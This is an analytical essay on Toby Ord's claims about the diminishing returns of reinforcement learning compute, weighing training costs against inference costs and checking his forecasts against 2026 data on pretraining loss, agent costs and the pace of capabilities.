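No developer would pursue a gain through RL alone if it could also scale pretraining. Ord said in February 2026, while answering questions about his essays in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), that he did not expect companies to stop scaling any kind of compute. He suggested dividing compute in proportion to what each kind adds per doubling, perhaps 3 parts pretraining to 1 part RL and 2 parts inference. An exponent of 3 implies the same 3 to 1 split between pretraining and RL. If a developer keeps that ratio and scales both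 tenfold, the gain is a third larger than from the extra pretraining alone, and the run costs ten times as much.

By that rule, xAI's equal split gave RL too much, since an equal split is best only if the exponent is 1. xAI may have had a steeper RL curve than Ord assumed, or it may have misjudged. It may also have wanted skills that existing text does not teach, in which case comparing the two methods on a shared benchmark would not measure what it wanted from RL. The balanced plan also depends on having more text to train on, and Ord expects the pretraining part of his ratio to shrink as high-quality text runs out.

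RL needs labour as well as compute. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes how trainers must build a specialised environment for each kind of task, such as a mock banking website with almost every step a user might take. A June 2026 essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that the need to build these environments explains why models have been slow to improve at using ordinary software. A thousand copies of a model can practise on a thousand copies of a code repository, but a shop like Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots trying its checkout, so someone has to build a replica first, which takes a lot of labour.

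### Longer answers, paid for at every use

Ord concludes that if RL compute becomes too expensive to scale, the remaining way to get better results from more compute is to let models write longer answers, which the developer pays for each time the model is used. Having more users lowers the training cost per user but not the cost of each answer.

Ord's figures imply a rule for choosing between more RL and longer answers. Let T be the cost of the current training run and D the cost of serving the model over its lifetime at its present answer length. Ten times as much RL produces the same gain as answers three times as long, which add 2D to the bill. When RL is 1% of the training cost (s = 0.01), the extra RL adds 0.09T, so it is cheaper than longer answers if D is more than about a twentieth of T. When RL and pretraining cost the same, the extra RL adds 4.5T, and D has to be more than 2.25T.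 That tenfold increase makes the training run 5.5 times as expensive, and a second one is cheaper than longer answers only if serving costs more than 4.1 times that larger amount. Ord writes that leading developers already spend more on serving models than on training them, so for a widely used model a tenfold increase from the point where RL and pretraining cost the same could still pay off, but a second probably would not.

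In December 2025, Ord looked for signs that costs per use were already rising. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) defines an agent's hourly cost as the price of running it on a task that it completes half the time, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. Ord read the costs off a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5.

| Worker | Cost per hour of human work | On tasks of what length |
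|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | any |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | its cheapest point |
| Grok 4 | $13 | where its performance levels off |
| GPT-5 | $13 | about 45 minutes |
| GPT-5 | $120 | 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | its cheapest point |
| o3 | $350 | 1.5 hours |

GPT-5 cost about $10 on a 45-minute task and about $240 on a two-hour task, or 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. On tasks at the limit of its ability, o3 cost nearly three times as much as an engineer and failed half the time.

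Ord also found that models able to handle longer tasks tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their cheapest points. He calls this moderate evidence, but it may be weaker, because the chart covers few models and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were still estimates, which he suspects were several times too high. If hourly costs do rise with task length, METR's headline measurements include longer tasks than models can do affordably, because METR gives each model as much compute as it can use.

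### Falling prices and more valuable tasks

Epoch AI replied that these costs do not last. Ord had compared models that were the best available when they came out, but the price of reaching any fixed level of ability then drops quickly. In Epoch's example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

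Epoch AI estimates "very roughly" that the cost of a given task falls five- to tenfold each year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years. If o3's hourly cost fell at these rates, it would drop below an engineer's within six to eight months. High costs would then delay the use of a new ability by months.

Costs fall because chips improve, software gets more out of each chip, and developers train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Developers also train smaller models on a large model's answers, which lowers the cost of existing abilities but not of new ones. Epoch AI says that very small models may never become good general agents, that models trained on a larger model's answers tend to be brittle, and that benchmarks probably overstate their abilities.

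Cursor's Composer 2.5 is a commercial example. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding at a much lower price. Cursor built it on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Cursor did not have to pay for most of the pretraining.

Another reply is that harder tasks are worth more. In the discussion thread, Ben West pointed to an OpenAI chart on which the company's compute and revenue both tripled each year, and asked whether the value of AI work might be growing as fast as its cost. Ord's hourly comparison assumes that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, which West found implausible. Ord doubted that compute was causing the revenue and thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could buy.

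Better evidence on value came from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on how its researchers use coding agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. In separate questions about what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff. The researchers don't pay for the agents, and list prices are probably well above what the agents cost OpenAI to run. Still, the researchers use them heavily while knowing what else the compute could do. The update also supports Ord's point that spending on use keeps growing even as the price of any given task falls.

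According to the essay on Patel's site, RL optimists argue that wasteful training is a one-time cost spread over billions of sessions. That argument works for the 5.5-fold increase beyond parity but not for a 500,000-fold increase, which no number of sessions would pay for.

### Ord's forecast and the record of 2026

In October 2025, Ord expected ten times more RL to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He also said developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. He softened both points in the version he posted the following month, allowing for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL and saying developers "may be losing" that ability.

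In February 2026 he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that RL could grow about tenfold before reaching parity with pretraining compute, and then tenfold again, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 with ten times the usual pretraining compute. By the cost formula, the first step would multiply total training compute by 1.8 and the second by 5.5, for a combined factor of ten. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027, with compute scaling contributing perhaps half as much to progress as it had since 2020.

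Few developers disclosed RL's share of their compute in 2026, and Cursor gave the clearest figure. According to Digital Applied, a digital agency that summarised the company's announcement, Composer 1.5 used 20 times as much RL as Composer 1 on the same base model, and its post-training compute exceeded the base model's pretraining compute. If the excess was small, s rose from about 0.05 to 1 and total compute nearly doubled. The announcement described steady gains with no plateau, but Cursor measured them on its own benchmark.

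Cursor then put more into pretraining. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the next model began with further next-token training on code, because a lower pretraining loss led to better results from RL. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that by the time of Composer 2.5, the company was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. Ord's ratio implies that a developer that had reached parity should put more into pretraining, as Cursor did.

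Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, told Kantrowitz in February that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from under a quarter six months earlier. That share measures demand for tasks and environments, which may not track compute.

OpenAI's record suggests how much RL and longer answers achieved before pretraining began improving again. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, so about 18 months of gains came from post-training. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity (average next-token loss on text held out of training) of 13 base models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a newsletter essay, notes that log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. This fits Ord's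 account of 2024 and 2025.

Later data from OpenAI match this less well. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. If the measurements are right, OpenAI had found a way to improve its base models again just when Ord feared that none was left.

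Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text, and it changed how its models split text into tokens partway through the series. The newsletter essay considers an artefact possible but unlikely. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, proposes instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line reflects a one-time catch-up, and its slope is a poor guide to 2027. Ord had predicted in February that developers would return to pretraining for whatever gains remained.

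Overall progress did not slow in 2026, according to the best available measurements. METR investigated Anthropic with unusual access to its internal information. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), according to another newsletter essay, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up, although Anthropic redacted parts of the analysis. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view from METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

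Faster progress of this kind does not contradict Ord's claim about RL, which concerns the return on extra compute, not the pace of research. He had also allowed that METR's measurements might keep rising because they ignore cost. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) suggests that long, RL-trained reasoning is probably behind the faster trend in general capabilities. He also reports that some models now keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they used on any task in training. If that holds up, it lowers the cost of RL, since developers would not have to train on episodes as long as the tasks they want done. However, a model can read only so much text at once, about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, and has to summarise its earlier work to go on. Ord guesses that longer reasoning helps somewhat less beyond that point.

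Progress also looks slower on work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, argues that from June to October the length of task OpenAI's agents could do reliably inside the company grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's benchmark implied. This fits Ord's expectation that benchmark gains would become a weaker sign of progress elsewhere.

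His most pessimistic remark, that more compute might no longer produce more intelligence, looks wrong if OpenAI's loss figures are accurate. His forecast of slowing from 2027 cannot be checked yet. His central claim, that further RL compute yields little improvement, remains untested because the developers that could test it do not publish their training compute. In 2026 they also changed their base models, RL methods, tasks and answer lengths all at once. A clean test would need several versions of one large base model, each trained with a different, disclosed amount of RL and scored at the same answer length.
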